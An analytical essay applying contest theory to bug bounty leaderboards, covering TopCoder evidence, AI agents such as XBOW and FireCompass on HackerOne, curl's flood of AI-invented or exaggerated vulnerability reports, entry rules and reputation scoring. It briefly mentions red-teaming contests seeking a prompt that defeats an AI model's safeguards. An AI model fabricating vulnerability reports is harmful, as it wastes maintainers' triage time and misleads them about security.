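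In one of their examples, skill multiplies the effect of a player's own effort and shrinks the effect of the rival's. If one player is 10 per cent stronger on this scale, that player's effort rises from 1 to 1.1 and the weaker player's falls from 1 to about 0.91, so total effort rises very slightly, from 2 to 2.01. *Simple equilibria in general contests* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2022) also found that making contestants more unequal can increase effort.

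Which version fits bug hunting depends on the kind of advantage a skilled contributor has. A private collection of scripts that finds the same few flaws on every new target is a head start. Knowing where to look makes each further hour more productive, so the favourite loses more by stopping early. Most strong contributors presumably have some of both advantages.

Contributors' beliefs about the skill gap matter as well as the gap itself. *Confidence Heterogeneity in Tournaments and Contests* (2024) models ability as making effort more productive, so people with little confidence in their ability expect extra effort to add little to their output. A capable newcomer who underestimates their skill may therefore behave much like an underdog.

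*Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) separates the responses of stronger and weaker players using 4,776 professional darts matches between more than 400 players from 2010 to 2020. Darts is suitable because players take turns and can't directly interfere with each other's throws, and because the draw randomly pairs highly ranked players with lower-ranked ones. As the skill gap widened, the underdog performed worse, even at moderate gaps. The favourite performed somewhat better, mainly because of improvement among the very best players. Favourites therefore won more often than the difference in skill alone would predict.

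Brox and Goller suggest that favourites may choke in close matches, or that the prospect of losing to a much weaker opponent spurs them on. But darts performance depends on accuracy, which trying harder doesn't necessarily improve. A darts player also has to finish the match, whereas a bug hunter can stop at any time without telling anyone. The underdog's decline is therefore the safer finding to apply to bug hunters. It is still unclear whether leading bug hunters try less hard.

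### A field of many contributors

When more than two unequal players compete, it is hard to say who works hardest. *Player strength and effort in contests* points out that two unequal players always have an equilibrium in which they choose the same effort, but with more players the equations no longer give a simple ranking of efforts.

*Robust Tournaments* (2025), which studies contests among equals, attributes the incentive to near ties at the cutoffs where the reward changes, since a little more effort there changes someone's rank. When skill differs, the same reasoning implies that a contestant's distance from the nearest cutoff matters more than their distance from the leader. For most people competing for a place on a 100-name leaderboard, that cutoff is hundredth place.

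This assumes that people know roughly how they compare with their rivals. In many contests they know their own ability but not who else will enter. Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela modeled that situation in a 2001 paper, and Boudreau and colleagues adapted the model to study TopCoder. In it, n contributors compete for a smaller number of prizes, worth V1 for first place, V2 for second and so on. Each contributor knows their own ability, a, and how common each level of ability is among potential rivals. Luck plays no part, so the best performance always wins. A performance of b points costs a contributor δ(a) × b, where δ(a) is the cost per point, which is lower for more able people.

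In equilibrium, someone of ability a produces

b(a) = Σj Vj × ∫ [1/δ(z)] × [dPj(z)/dz] dz

where the integral runs from 0 to a, and Pj(z) is the probability that a person of ability z comes jth in ability among n. With one prize, the formula is easiest to follow from the bottom of the field upwards. The least able person cannot win and produces nothing. Someone slightly more able has a slightly better chance of winning. Their performance must be higher by just enough that the extra cost equals the extra expected prize money, since otherwise people would gain by performing like someone a little stronger or weaker. Dividing the extra prize money by the cost per point gives the extra performance, and the integral adds up these steps.

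For example, suppose there is one prize of $1,000 and that a point costs $10 for the least able person and $1 for the most able. Let u be the share of potential rivals whom a contributor outclasses, and let each dollar of effort produce (1 + 9u)/10 points. The formula then reduces to

b = 100 × [uⁿ⁻¹ + 9 × (n − 1)/n × uⁿ]

| Share of potential rivals outclassed | Points with 5 contributors | Points with 10 contributors | Change |
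|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 29 | 1 | −28 |
| 80% | 277 | 100 | −177 |
| 95% | 639 | 548 | −91 |
| 99% | 781 | 824 | +43 |
| 100% | 820 | 910 | +90 |

Expanding a contest from five people to ten hardly affects the contributor at the 20th percentile, who was already doing almost nothing. The median contributor's chance of being the best falls from 6 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and they practically stop working. The largest fall in points is among more skilled contributors who had been working hard but aren't good enough to expect to win the larger contest.

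The most able person wins whether they have four rivals or nine. With four, they spend $820 on winning and keep $180 of the prize. With nine, they spend $910 and keep $90, because someone nearly as good is more likely to have entered. Less able contributors don't have this margin, because competition uses up most of what they could expect to gain.

An organiser who cares only about the winning entry would therefore prefer the larger field. The effect on total output is less obvious, but in this example the total rises from 700 points to 836 because there are twice as many people, even though average performance falls from 140 points to 84.

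These figures assume that each extra point is equally hard for a given person to earn. If tiredness makes later points harder, the results may change. *The effect of competition in contests* (2024) cites work by Fang, Noe and Strack on equally able contestants, in which making the prizes more competitive lowers effort if each additional unit of effort is harder than the last, and raises it if each is easier.

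### The TopCoder test

Boudreau and colleagues tested the model on TopCoder's weekly algorithm contests between 2005 and 2007. Contestants had 75 minutes to write programs that solved three problems, typically worth 250, 500 and 1,000 points. Automated tests determined whether each solution was correct, and a correct solution earned fewer points the longer the contestant took after opening the problem.

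Several hundred people usually registered for an event. TopCoder placed them at random in virtual rooms, and the top two in each room won cash. The prize fund was about $5,000 per event, and the average winner received $110. Contestants could see the ratings of everyone in their room, but they did not know before the start who or how many their rivals would be.

TopCoder's rule for setting room sizes made the experiment possible. It opened as few rooms as it could while keeping each to 20 people or fewer, so 300 registrants filled 15 rooms of 20, while 301 needed 16 rooms of about 19. Room size therefore depended on the remainder when the number of registrants was divided by 20, which has no obvious connection with how hard or attractive the event was. Between 5 and 7 per cent of registrants did not show up, which added some further variation. Boudreau and colleagues found no significant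 correlation between the number of people in a room and the distribution of their skill.

The study covered contests with cash prizes in the upper of TopCoder's two divisions, where ratings were more reliable. The sample included 755 contests, each in its own room, and 2,775 contestants, who appeared 14,042 times in all. Rooms held 15 to 20 people, averaging 18.7. The average score was 271 points, and scores varied widely.

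Boudreau and colleagues estimated the expected score for each combination of skill rating and room size, without assuming that the theory was right, and then compared rooms of 17 with rooms of 19. At the lowest ratings, the two extra rivals made no detectable difference. As ratings rose, the effect on scores became increasingly negative, then less negative, and finally positive, with the largest gain at the very top. Only about 5 per cent of the observations were in the range where more rivals meant a higher score.

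The model predicts this shape. Under its formulas, when the number of contestants rises from 17 to 19, the curve must start rising no later than the 94th percentile of ability and must be above zero for the most able person. The pattern also held across other room sizes, with 12 of the 15 possible comparisons giving significant results of the same kind. The other three, which all started from rooms of 18 or 19, showed effects close to zero.

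Boudreau and colleagues then fitted the Moldovanu–Sela formula to the scores. It explained 33 per cent of the variation, almost the same as the flexible estimate, so imposing the theory's restrictions barely reduced its accuracy. The fitted model gives even the least able contestants a score of 138, so contestants were apparently willing to do some work without any prospect of a prize. It also implies that people valued places well below the two that paid cash. This makes sense if they cared about their rating, which employers such as Google and Microsoft consulted when looking for talent. However, the values for individual places are too erratic to take literally, with a large one for tenth place and none for third or fourth.

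Because room sizes were random, this is strong evidence that extra rivals caused the changes in score. It is weaker evidence about effort, which nobody observed directly, and some people may perform worse in a crowd even when they try as hard. The experiment also provides little evidence about much larger changes in the field, such as going from 20 contributors to 2,000, and it excludes the beginners in the lower division. Among AI safety events, a short red-teaming competition in which everyone attacks the same model comes closest to these conditions.

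### Free choice of target, open-ended search and no fixed end

Once a TopCoder contest starts, a discouraged contestant can only work less or leave, whereas bug hunters can look for flaws elsewhere. In the two-person example with a skill gap of 10 points and nothing for the loser, the underdog can expect about $198 in prize money for $91 worth of effort, a net gain of $107. If another programme offers a net $150 for the same fortnight, the underdog will switch to it. The favourite can expect a net $960 and stays, but has no reason to work hard for the prize without a rival. A modest skill gap can thus end the competition, even though both people would have kept working if they had nowhere else to go.

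Maillart and colleagues found that contributors have good reason to move between programmes. They calculated the expected payoff by multiplying the chance that a contributor reaches a given number of finds by the total reward for that many finds. Within one programme, the expected payoff at the tenth find is about 35 per cent of that at the first. Across all programmes together, it rises by about half from the first find to the tenth. The calculation leaves out the cost of the contributor's time, which was not in the data.

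Contributors seem to follow these incentives. Each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. Discoveries also tend to peak soon after a programme opens, and on the fitted curve they fall to about 40 per cent of their first-week level by the tenth week. So if reports fall after an organiser introduces a ranking, the cause may be discouragement from the ranking, the programme's age, or the launch of another programme.

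Later data suggest that contributors became more loyal to particular organisations. For each contributor with at least two reports in a year, Wachs divided the number of reports by the number of organisations that received them. The average rose from between two and three reports per organisation in the platform's early years to nearly four by 2020 and 2021. Some contributors have apparently found targets that suit them. An underdog on the platform's main leaderboard may be the favourite at a company whose software they know well.

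The size of the skill gap also depends on how the organiser describes the programme. Jo followed 156 public programmes on HackerOne from January 2015 to February 2019 and recorded how much their written policies said about rewards and scope. More detailed policies attracted more contributors, but these were less skilled on average and differed more from one another. Jo suggests that uncertainty about being paid deters people who are less likely to succeed. Clarifying the rules is worthwhile in itself, but it may therefore widen the skill gap.

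The search for bugs is open-ended, which probably softens the discouragement effect. At TopCoder everyone solves the same three problems, and the stronger programmer usually solves more of them. In a large piece of software, contributors look in different places and think in different ways, so a weaker one may well find something that a stronger one missed. Luck particular to each contributor therefore matters more, which reduces discouragement in an unequal field up to a point. Bounties also give people with no hope of reaching the leaderboard a reason to report what they find. In Wachs's data, the median visible payment was $300.

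Adding contributors may be worthwhile even if each of them tries a little less hard. Maillart and colleagues found that programmes with twice as many contributors had slightly more than twice as many rewarded bugs. This doesn't prove that the extra people caused the extra finds, because a programme with many easy bugs will attract more people. Bug hunters also lose a bounty when someone else reports the same bug first, whereas at TopCoder one person's solution doesn't stop anyone else from solving the same problem.

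Finally, a bug bounty has no fixed end, and the gap that matters keeps changing. Suppose, though, that a platform gives prizes for a season of fixed length, and that one of two equally skilled contributors is 15 points behind. If the difference in their luck has a standard deviation of 5 points a week, then with twelve weeks left the one behind has a 19 per cent chance of catching up. With one week left, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. Bad luck early in the season can therefore do the same damage as a lack of skill, and giving up becomes more sensible as the end approaches. Leaders may ease off too. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study by Casas-Arce and Martínez-Jerez of a contest over several periods, in which leaders reduced their effort as their lead grew.

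A rolling board such as HackerOne's 90-day leaderboard has no final week. Old points expire, so a contributor who is far behind today may be level with the leader in three months, even if the leader does nothing wrong. This prevents an early lead from becoming permanent, but it doesn't close a gap in skill. Someone who finds half as many flaws as the leader every month will still be behind after the old points expire.

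## Controlling who enters: automated agents, mass submissions and shortlists

The skill gaps on a leaderboard depend on who enters. *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, by HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins, reports that the company began admitting automated agents under special rules in February 2025. An automated agent is an AI system that searches for flaws and drafts reports with little human help. By June, one of these agents, XBOW, led HackerOne's US leaderboard.

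XBOW is an AI agent built by a start-up of the same name. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, it was the first non-human to top HackerOne's leaderboard and had reported 285 vulnerabilities. A person chooses a website and sometimes supplies login details, then the agent looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. Language models often produce reports of flaws that don't exist, so XBOW's developers use conventional, rule-based software to check each apparent success. Staff also validate the findings before submission, as HackerOne requires. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* reported that the company had sorted through programme rules by hand and built software to pick the targets most likely to repay the cost. XBOW's rank therefore reflected its staff's judgement about targets as well as the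 agent's ability.

### Was it fair to rank XBOW against individuals?

Critics objected to comparing a company's tool with people working alone. Prins accepted the point, telling CyberScoop that XBOW had several people and venture capital behind it. It could also work around the clock. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, said that running it cost more than it had earned in bounties. Someone who lives on bounties could not sustain that loss for long. Critics also thought that XBOW had climbed the ranking by reporting many simple flaws. Prins said that its findings were mostly of low to medium severity, and that such tools struggled with flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a loophole in a company's approval process.

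One argument for admitting AI agents is that a valid report benefits the client equally whoever or whatever wrote it. Prins advised clients to "treat AIs like humans" and judge them by the quality of their reports. Many individuals use AI too, so a rule against it would have excluded much of the competition. De Moor disputed that XBOW found only simple flaws and promised to publish harder examples. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, explained that XBOW competed in public because it had already passed artificial tests, including 104 scenarios built by the company, and needed real, well-defended targets to show that it could match a human.

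The leaderboard was a fair record of what clients had received, but a poor comparison of skill or effort because the entrants had such different resources.

HackerOne responded by listing individuals separately from what it calls AI-powered collectives. In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, Prins said the change would show how contributors achieved their results. The lists are divided by who is competing, not by whether they use AI, so a person working alone with AI tools can still compete as an individual. The separation gives individuals back the places that companies had taken, but not the bounties, because an agent on another board still searches the same programmes and can find a flaw first.

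XBOW then took first place worldwide for the second quarter of 2025. In August Waisman announced that the company would stop trying to climb the leaderboard and focus on testing customers' software before release. A contributor like this doesn't fit the contest models well, because it wanted a high rank largely as proof to show customers. It was willing to spend more than the bounties were worth, and it lost interest in the ranking once it had won.

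### What FireCompass's ranks cost

A year later, another company, FireCompass, tried to reach the top cheaply. Its *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026) describes a three-month run whose budget covered AI use, cloud computing and human oversight. HackerOne did not verify the company's figures, and FireCompass had an incentive to present them favourably because it sells automated security testing. Its agents submitted 204 reports, 150 of them in the main period from April to June.

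| Outcome of the 150 reports | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 19 | 12.7% |
| Duplicate of someone else's report | 58 | 38.7% |
| Other, including any still under review | 73 | 48.7% |

Of the 150 reports, 18 were still under review at the end, and at least 55 others must have been neither accepted nor marked as duplicates. If FireCompass spent its full budget, each accepted report cost about $790. The company did not say how much it earned in bounties.

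The company nevertheless reported third place on the US board and first place for one type of flaw in the previous quarter. For the current quarter, which was less than a month old, it reported second place for critical reputation and first among newcomers. These were its best positions on HackerOne's business boards, which rank businesses separately from individuals. It did not say how many rivals were active on each board. In a small field, nineteen accepted reports may be enough for third place even if that total would be unremarkable in a larger one.

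Another weakness of rank as a measure of skill is that it depends on who reports a flaw first. FireCompass's agents found at least 77 real flaws but got credit for only 19, because other people had already reported the rest. The same agents might have ranked much higher, with no improvement in ability, if they had searched less crowded targets or searched a week earlier. Rank is also a weak sign of effort when a contributor can pay for more hours of searching. A client who sees an agent move up ten places cannot tell whether its developers improved it or just ran it for longer.

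### Does a dominant rival make others give up?

The discouragement effect suggests that people will work less hard if an unbeatable rival joins the contest. In the best-known test, *Quitters Never Win* (2011), Jennifer Brown compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods. She estimated that when Woods played, the others took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and 0.8 more over the whole tournament. The tournament difference is around 0.3 per cent of the roughly 280 strokes a professional takes over four rounds. The effect also varied with how well Woods was playing, which is consistent with his rivals responding to their chances of winning.

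Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman re-examined Brown's evidence and argued that it did not support her conclusion. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, in *Do Tournaments With Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (2020), found little evidence that superstars made their rivals perform worse. Woods chose which tournaments to play, and if he preferred those with harder courses, his rivals would score worse there whether or not they felt discouraged. The result therefore depends on how well the analysis adjusts for course difficulty.

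The golf evidence therefore gives little reason to expect one dominant agent to make everyone else try less hard. A single agent at the top also moves each person down only one place, which matters little except to people competing for first place or sitting just above a cutoff. But unlike Woods, who could not play another golfer's shots, an agent can take bounties that other people would have earned, including people who don't care about rank. Many agents could also fill most of a 100-name board, which is a much bigger change than adding one superstar.

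So far, many bug hunters seem to have changed what they look for. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague reported that 68 per cent of respondents to the company's 2026 survey said AI had pushed them towards more complex flaws with higher bounties. Total payouts to researchers rose by 26 per cent year on year in the first half of 2026, but Sprague expected routine findings to become harder to earn money from, and newcomers have often started with those. A survey of active hunters also cannot show how many have stopped.

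### A flood that outlasted the bounty

Even agents that never reach a leaderboard add to the work of checking reports. Tony Lee, who runs triage at HackerOne, dated the start of the surge in reports to February 2026, when more capable AI models and tools came out (*Navigating the AI Wave*, 2026). Reports in the third quarter were 130 per cent above the previous year's level. Public programmes were affected more than private ones, and programmes covering open-source code were affected especially badly, because many people ran similar AI tools on the same code and submitted the same flaws. The software company Elastic, which used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, saw a sharp rise in the first half of 2026. Its analysts spent most of their time on reports they eventually closed as informative or not applicable.

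Curl, a free tool for transferring data, no longer pays for vulnerability reports. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Its bounty programme paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities between April 2019 and January 2026. In earlier years, more than 15 per cent of reports were real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5 per cent in 2025 as people sent in reports that AI had invented or exaggerated. Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for such reports, and moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub.

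The number of reports fell substantially at first. Stenberg noted that the change of platform might have contributed, and he moved back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without offering money. Reports then surged again, averaging more than one a day, about twice the 2025 rate. These reports were much better. Stenberg wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, leaving the harder problem of "high volume, high quality." He reported in a later post (2026) that more than 11 per cent of the year's reports were confirmed vulnerabilities and about 43 per cent described ordinary bugs with no effect on security.

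Curl's team accepted no vulnerability reports in July and reopened on 3 August, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), a news item on the Russian site linux.org.ru. By October, about ten new reports were arriving each day during one especially busy stretch (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October people should report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that more volunteers could help. He conceded that this would give attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws. The team had also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time.

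Curl's experience shows that removing the bounty isn't enough to stop a flood of reports once they are easy to produce. Some people presumably report for public credit, to test their tools or to help. Curl's experience doesn't show that the bounty had no effect, since better AI tools arrived within weeks of its end. There was already reason to doubt that money was the whole explanation, because HackerOne had found that report volume at other open-source programmes that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply.

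### Track records, identity checks and deposits

Organisers who still want reports from strangers can limit how many each person sends. GitHub added a minimum signal requirement to its public programme in July 2026, but lets people below it send up to four initial reports. If each report has the same independent chance of being valid, a newcomer who is right one time in five has a 59 per cent chance of at least one success in four attempts, compared with 19 per cent for someone who is right one time in twenty. The allowance gives reasonably capable newcomers a fair chance while limiting the work careless ones can cause.

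GitHub intends the public programme to supply participants for its better-paid private one, which a newcomer can enter through steady, modest work. The private programme also offers faster responses and closer contact with GitHub's engineers, which are valuable to someone deciding whether to spend weeks on one company's code.

The maintainers of Node.js, a system for running programs written in JavaScript, went further. They received over 30 reports in a month and could no longer cope, according to *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). They first required a signal of 1.0, with a limited allowance for newcomers. On 19 February they stopped newcomers with no signal from reporting through HackerOne and asked them to contact the team on the messaging service Slack instead. One project can do this because newcomers can build a record elsewhere, but if every programme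 did the same, nobody new could earn a first signal.

Trial allowances and bans work only if people cannot start again under another name. In the third quarter of 2026 HackerOne began requiring contributors to verify their identity before submitting to any programme that pays bounties, but left unpaid programmes open to everyone. Identity checks make a bad record harder to escape, though they don't measure skill. HackerOne also started automatically closing clear-cut duplicates, spam and other unsuccessful reports, with a person reviewing the decision if the contributor objects. Lee said that the proportion of useful reports was improving, but HackerOne made these changes at around the same time, so it is unclear which of them helped.

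*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists the rules adopted by several smaller platforms, many of which specialize in the code behind cryptocurrencies.

| Platform | Rule | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Immunefi | One report every 24 hours until the first paid report | Newcomers |
| Code4rena | Submission limits that depend on past accuracy | People with low scores |
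| Sherlock | No payout below a minimum number and share of valid reports | Newcomers and inaccurate contributors |
| Cantina | A deposit for each report | Everyone |

Cantina keeps the deposit if a report is spam or low-effort AI output, and refunds it if the contributor made an honest mistake. Suppose the deposit is $50 and a valid report earns $500. Someone who submits hundreds of unchecked reports, of which 2 per cent are valid, makes an average of $10 a report without a deposit. If they forfeit the deposit on every invalid report, they lose an average of $39 a report and have good reason to stop. A careful contributor whose reports are valid 40 per cent of the time still expects about $200 from each, provided the platform recognises honest mistakes. The deposit is a problem mainly for people who don't have $50 to spare or don't trust the platform's judgement.

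Stenberg rejected a fee for curl because he expected international payments, refunds and complaints to create more work, and thought a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws. His case is stronger now because curl's reports have changed since then. A deposit works well against invented reports, but curl's main difficulty now is a large number of careful reports about minor problems, from people who could reasonably expect to get their deposit back.

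### When a barrier costs more than it saves

Oyama and colleagues asked whether rules against spam benefit the companies whose programmes they protect. In their model, expert contributors and criminal attackers race to find the same severe flaws. Platform rules create what Oyama and colleagues call friction for contributors, such as the time needed to build a working demonstration or the risk of losing a deposit. Attackers don't use the platform, so they face no such friction.

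Experts join until the expected reward minus the cost of searching equals the friction. In equilibrium, the expected reward is twice the cost of searching, so the friction equals the cost of searching. Raising the friction therefore leaves fewer experts, each of whom searches harder. The company bears the costs of successful attacks, bounties and triage. Oyama and colleagues assume that the number of reports is proportional to the experts' total effort, and use β for the triage cost per unit of effort.

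The table shows their main example, in the model's own units.

| | Lower friction | Higher friction |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.1285 | 0.1750 |
| Experts taking part | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Effort of each expert | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Total effort | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Company's cost if triage is free | 13.10 | 14.28 |
| Company's cost if β = 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 |

Each remaining expert works about 17 per cent harder, but total effort falls by 60 per cent and attackers win more races. If triage is free, the rule leaves the company 1.18 worse off. The rule saves 5.57, the fall in total effort, for each unit of β, so it helps the company only when β is above 1.18/5.57, or about 0.21. This threshold is higher for companies with more to lose from an attack. If a successful attack costs the company 10 instead of 30, the threshold falls to 0.12.

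A platform could easily miss the damage. Each remaining expert's chance of being the first to find a severe flaw rises from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent, so the leaderboard and average earnings would show harder-working, more successful contributors. An organiser who tightens entry should therefore track the total number of valid severe reports as well as the results of the people who stay.

Oyama and colleagues also give a cautious test that companies can apply to their own records. A rule has certainly helped if its savings on triage and bounties exceed the drop in valid severe reports multiplied by the cost of one successful attack. Suppose a rule saves $60,000 and the company receives two fewer such reports. If an attack would cost $20,000, the rule was worthwhile. If it would cost $1 million, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may never find the two unreported flaws.

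The result depends on the company leaving its bounty unchanged. If it adjusts the bounty after the rule changes, friction never helps in the main example, because the company could have reduced the number of contributors by paying less. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from real programmes. More seriously, the model contains no low-quality reports, so it leaves out the main benefit such rules are meant to bring. It also assumes that attackers and contributors look for the same flaws, although studies that Oyama and colleagues cite suggest they often look in different places.

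The model applies less to newcomers than it may seem to. Its friction stands for rules that also burden established experts, such as deposits and compulsory demonstrations, and it leaves out how less skilled contributors respond. GitHub's four initial reports don't burden an expert with a good record in this way. They may still do harm later if they turn away people who would have become experts, which a single-period model cannot capture. Oyama and colleagues favour filters that remove worthless reports directly, as long as they rarely reject genuine ones.

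### Shortlists

A timed contest can also limit entry by admitting only the strongest applicants. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models this as a response to the rush of entries that AI tools have made possible. The organiser ranks applicants by ability, admits the top m, and announces the ability of the best applicant it rejected. Each finalist knows their own ability and that every rival is above this cutoff. As in the Moldovanu–Sela model, luck doesn't affect who wins, and each point takes a person the same amount of effort, with abler people needing less.

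Liu and colleagues found that the whole budget should go to the winner, whether the organiser wants the best possible single entry or the highest total. For the best single entry, the ideal shortlist in a very large field has just two people. Suppose that the prize is $1,000 and that the ablest possible contributor can produce one point per dollar. In a very large field, all the finalists are almost that able. A finalist who is stronger than a share P of the people who could have made the shortlist beats all m − 1 rivals with probability Pᵐ⁻¹. Competition pushes finalists to spend nearly all of what they can expect to win, so performance is about

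1,000 × Pᵐ⁻¹

For the strongest finalist, this averages 1,000 × m/(2m − 1).

| Finalists | Best performance | Total performance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 667 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 526 | 1,000 |
| Everyone | 500 | 1,000 |

A shortlist of two raises the best performance by a third compared with an open contest. Total performance stays the same because the finalists' extra work exactly replaces what the excluded people would have done.

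This is consistent with the TopCoder finding that the very best competitors do better with more rivals, because a larger random group is more likely to include someone close to them in ability. A shortlist provides that close rival directly, and announcing the cutoff lets both finalists know they are closely matched.

The organiser will rarely know applicants' abilities exactly, so Liu and colleagues simulated a contest in which the organiser's estimate was 60 per cent true ability and 40 per cent random noise. A shortlist of two still produced a better top performance than an open contest for all three distributions of ability they tried. However, they also found a case with a limited number of applicants in which a larger shortlist was better.

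The simulation assumes that everyone's ability is equally hard to judge, which is unrealistic for newcomers. An organiser might have three years of results for one applicant and none for another. Selecting by past rank would then exclude the newcomer even if they were better. The model also assumes that a point of performance is equally useful whoever produces it. That may be reasonable for a contest to find one excellent solution, such as a single prompt that defeats all of an AI model's safeguards. But in a bug bounty, different people notice different flaws, so two finalists would probably leave much of the software unsearched even if they worked very hard.

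An organiser who wants to discover newcomers could instead hold an open qualifying round on a shared target and choose the finalists by their results. Everyone would have the same chance to show their ability, but the organiser would again have to check every entry. The calculations above would also need revising, because applicants would spend effort on the qualifying round and might hold back there to appear weaker to their future rivals.

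## Choosing what the score counts in a bug bounty

Contributors who want a higher rank will favour the work that adds most to their score, so the scoring rule affects what they look for, how carefully they check their findings and when they report them.

HackerOne publishes its full rule for awarding reputation points, so readers can calculate what the rule rewards. The company introduced the points in October 2014, and the main values in its *Introducing Reputation* still apply. A report's total is the points for its outcome plus the points for any bounty.

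| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Accepted report | +7 |
| Duplicate, sent before the client resolved the original | +2 |
| Duplicate, sent after the client resolved the original but before publication | 0 |
| Informative | 0 |
| Not applicable, or duplicate of a published report | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |
| Bounty more than one standard deviation below the programme's mean | +10 |
| Bounty at the mean or up to one standard deviation below it | +15 |
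| Bounty less than one standard deviation above the mean | +25 |
| Bounty at least one standard deviation above the mean | +50 |

Suppose one contributor sends forty valid reports, all with bounties in the lowest band. Each earns 7 + 10 = 17 points, for a total of 680. A second contributor sends eight valid reports with bounties in the top band, which earn 57 points each, for a total of 456. The first contributor ranks higher, and the second would need four more top-band reports to move ahead.

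Other scoring rules give a different order. The table below applies several of them to forty low-severity flaws and eight critical ones. It includes the points in Intigriti's *Leaderboard, reputation and streak* and HackenProof's *Points Guide*, Cantina's reputation scores, and the separate milestone points that HackerOne uses to award badges and licences. HackerOne reputation is calculated as if the low-severity flaws earned bounties in the lowest band and the critical ones in the top band.

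| Measure | Forty low-severity flaws | Eight critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne reputation | 680 | 456 |
| Cantina reputation | 40 | 40 |
| Intigriti points | 200 | 320 |
| HackenProof points, before any for bounties | 400 | 800 |
| HackerOne milestone points | 120 | 400 |
| Payment at GitHub's prices | $10,000 | $80,000 |

A critical flaw is worth about three low-severity ones in HackerOne reputation, five on Cantina and forty at GitHub's prices. A contributor who wants both money and reputation may therefore have to choose between them. Microsoft removed that conflict on its own board in July 2026, when it began ranking its top researchers by bounty money, according to its *From points to payouts* (2026). It previously used points because bounties covered only some of its products, and it switched after extending them to many more. But ranking by money repeats any mistake in the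 price list. If a programme pays too little for a certain kind of flaw, contributors who specialise in it lose both money and rank.

HackerOne compares each bounty with the programme's own average, which lets people who work for clients with small budgets compete for rank. But a small bounty can then earn more points than a large one. If a programme's bounties average $200 with a standard deviation of $150, a $400 bounty earns 50 points. At a programme with an average of $6,000 and a standard deviation of $2,000, a $5,000 bounty earns only 15. Someone who cares only about rank therefore has an incentive to look for programmes where they can beat a low average.

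Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, asked 159 bug hunters to rate the benefits of the work. Reputation came second to last, ahead of non-monetary rewards such as branded clothing. They estimated that a contributor would choose money over reputation about four times out of five. The respondents also rated reputation systems among the least useful features of a platform, but rated invitations to private programmes much higher. A better score can lead to more invitations, so people may work for points even if they don't care about the points themselves.

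### When is a doubtful report worth sending?

Contributors often have to decide whether to report something that may not be a real flaw. Under HackerOne's rule, a failure closed as not applicable costs 5 points and a success with a bounty in the lowest band earns 17. If p is the chance of success, reporting raises the expected score when

17p > 5(1 − p)

that is, when p is above 5/22, or about 23 per cent. For a possible top-band flaw, the threshold is 5/62, or 8 per cent. If the contributor expects the client to close a failed report as informative, which costs nothing, any chance of success is enough.

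The client's thresholds may differ. Suppose checking a report costs $100 and a minor flaw is worth $250 to the client after it has paid the bounty. The client benefits from checking a report only if it has at least a 40 per cent chance of being valid, but contributors gain points by sending reports with a 25 or 30 per cent chance. For severe flaws, the mismatch is reversed. If a severe flaw is worth $10,000 to the client, a 5 per cent chance of finding one justifies a $100 check, but a contributor who sends the report can expect to lose about two points.

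Cantina deducts 3 points for a rejected finding and gives only 1 for a low-severity flaw, so a contributor must be more than 75 per cent sure of a low-severity finding to expect to gain points by reporting it. A high-severity or critical flaw earns 5 points, which lowers the threshold to 37.5 per cent. This scoring gives contributors a strong reason to check minor findings, though the threshold for serious ones is also high compared with HackerOne's.

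Intigriti deducts no points for invalid reports because it decided to reward contributors for valid work and not "punish them for occasional errors." On its board, someone who finds ten low-severity flaws gets 50 points whether they sent ten reports or a hundred. Intigriti separately records the percentage of each contributor's reports that are valid, and clients can look at it when choosing people for private programmes. Duplicates and informative reports count as valid, while spam, out-of-scope and not-applicable reports do not. A careless contributor can keep a good rank but may lose invitations. Whether that is enough to discourage careless reports depends on whether contributors want private work and whether clients check the figure.

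### Correcting for volume with averages

HackerOne also concluded that total points could hide the quality of a contributor's work. Its *Expanding Reputation* says reputation "occasionally obscured quality over quantity," so HackerOne introduced two averages. Signal is the average number of points per report for validity, from −10 to 7. Impact is the average number of points per bounty, from 0 to 50. HackerOne calculates each average only after a contributor has more than three reports or bounties that count toward it.

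In the earlier example, both contributors have a perfect Signal of 7 because all their reports were valid, but the first has an Impact of 10 and the second has 50. The 90-day board's formula uses both averages, so it can reverse their order. If both are at the 90th percentile for Signal, and the first is at the 20th percentile for Impact and the second at the 95th, the first scores 680 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 122 and the second scores 456 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 390.

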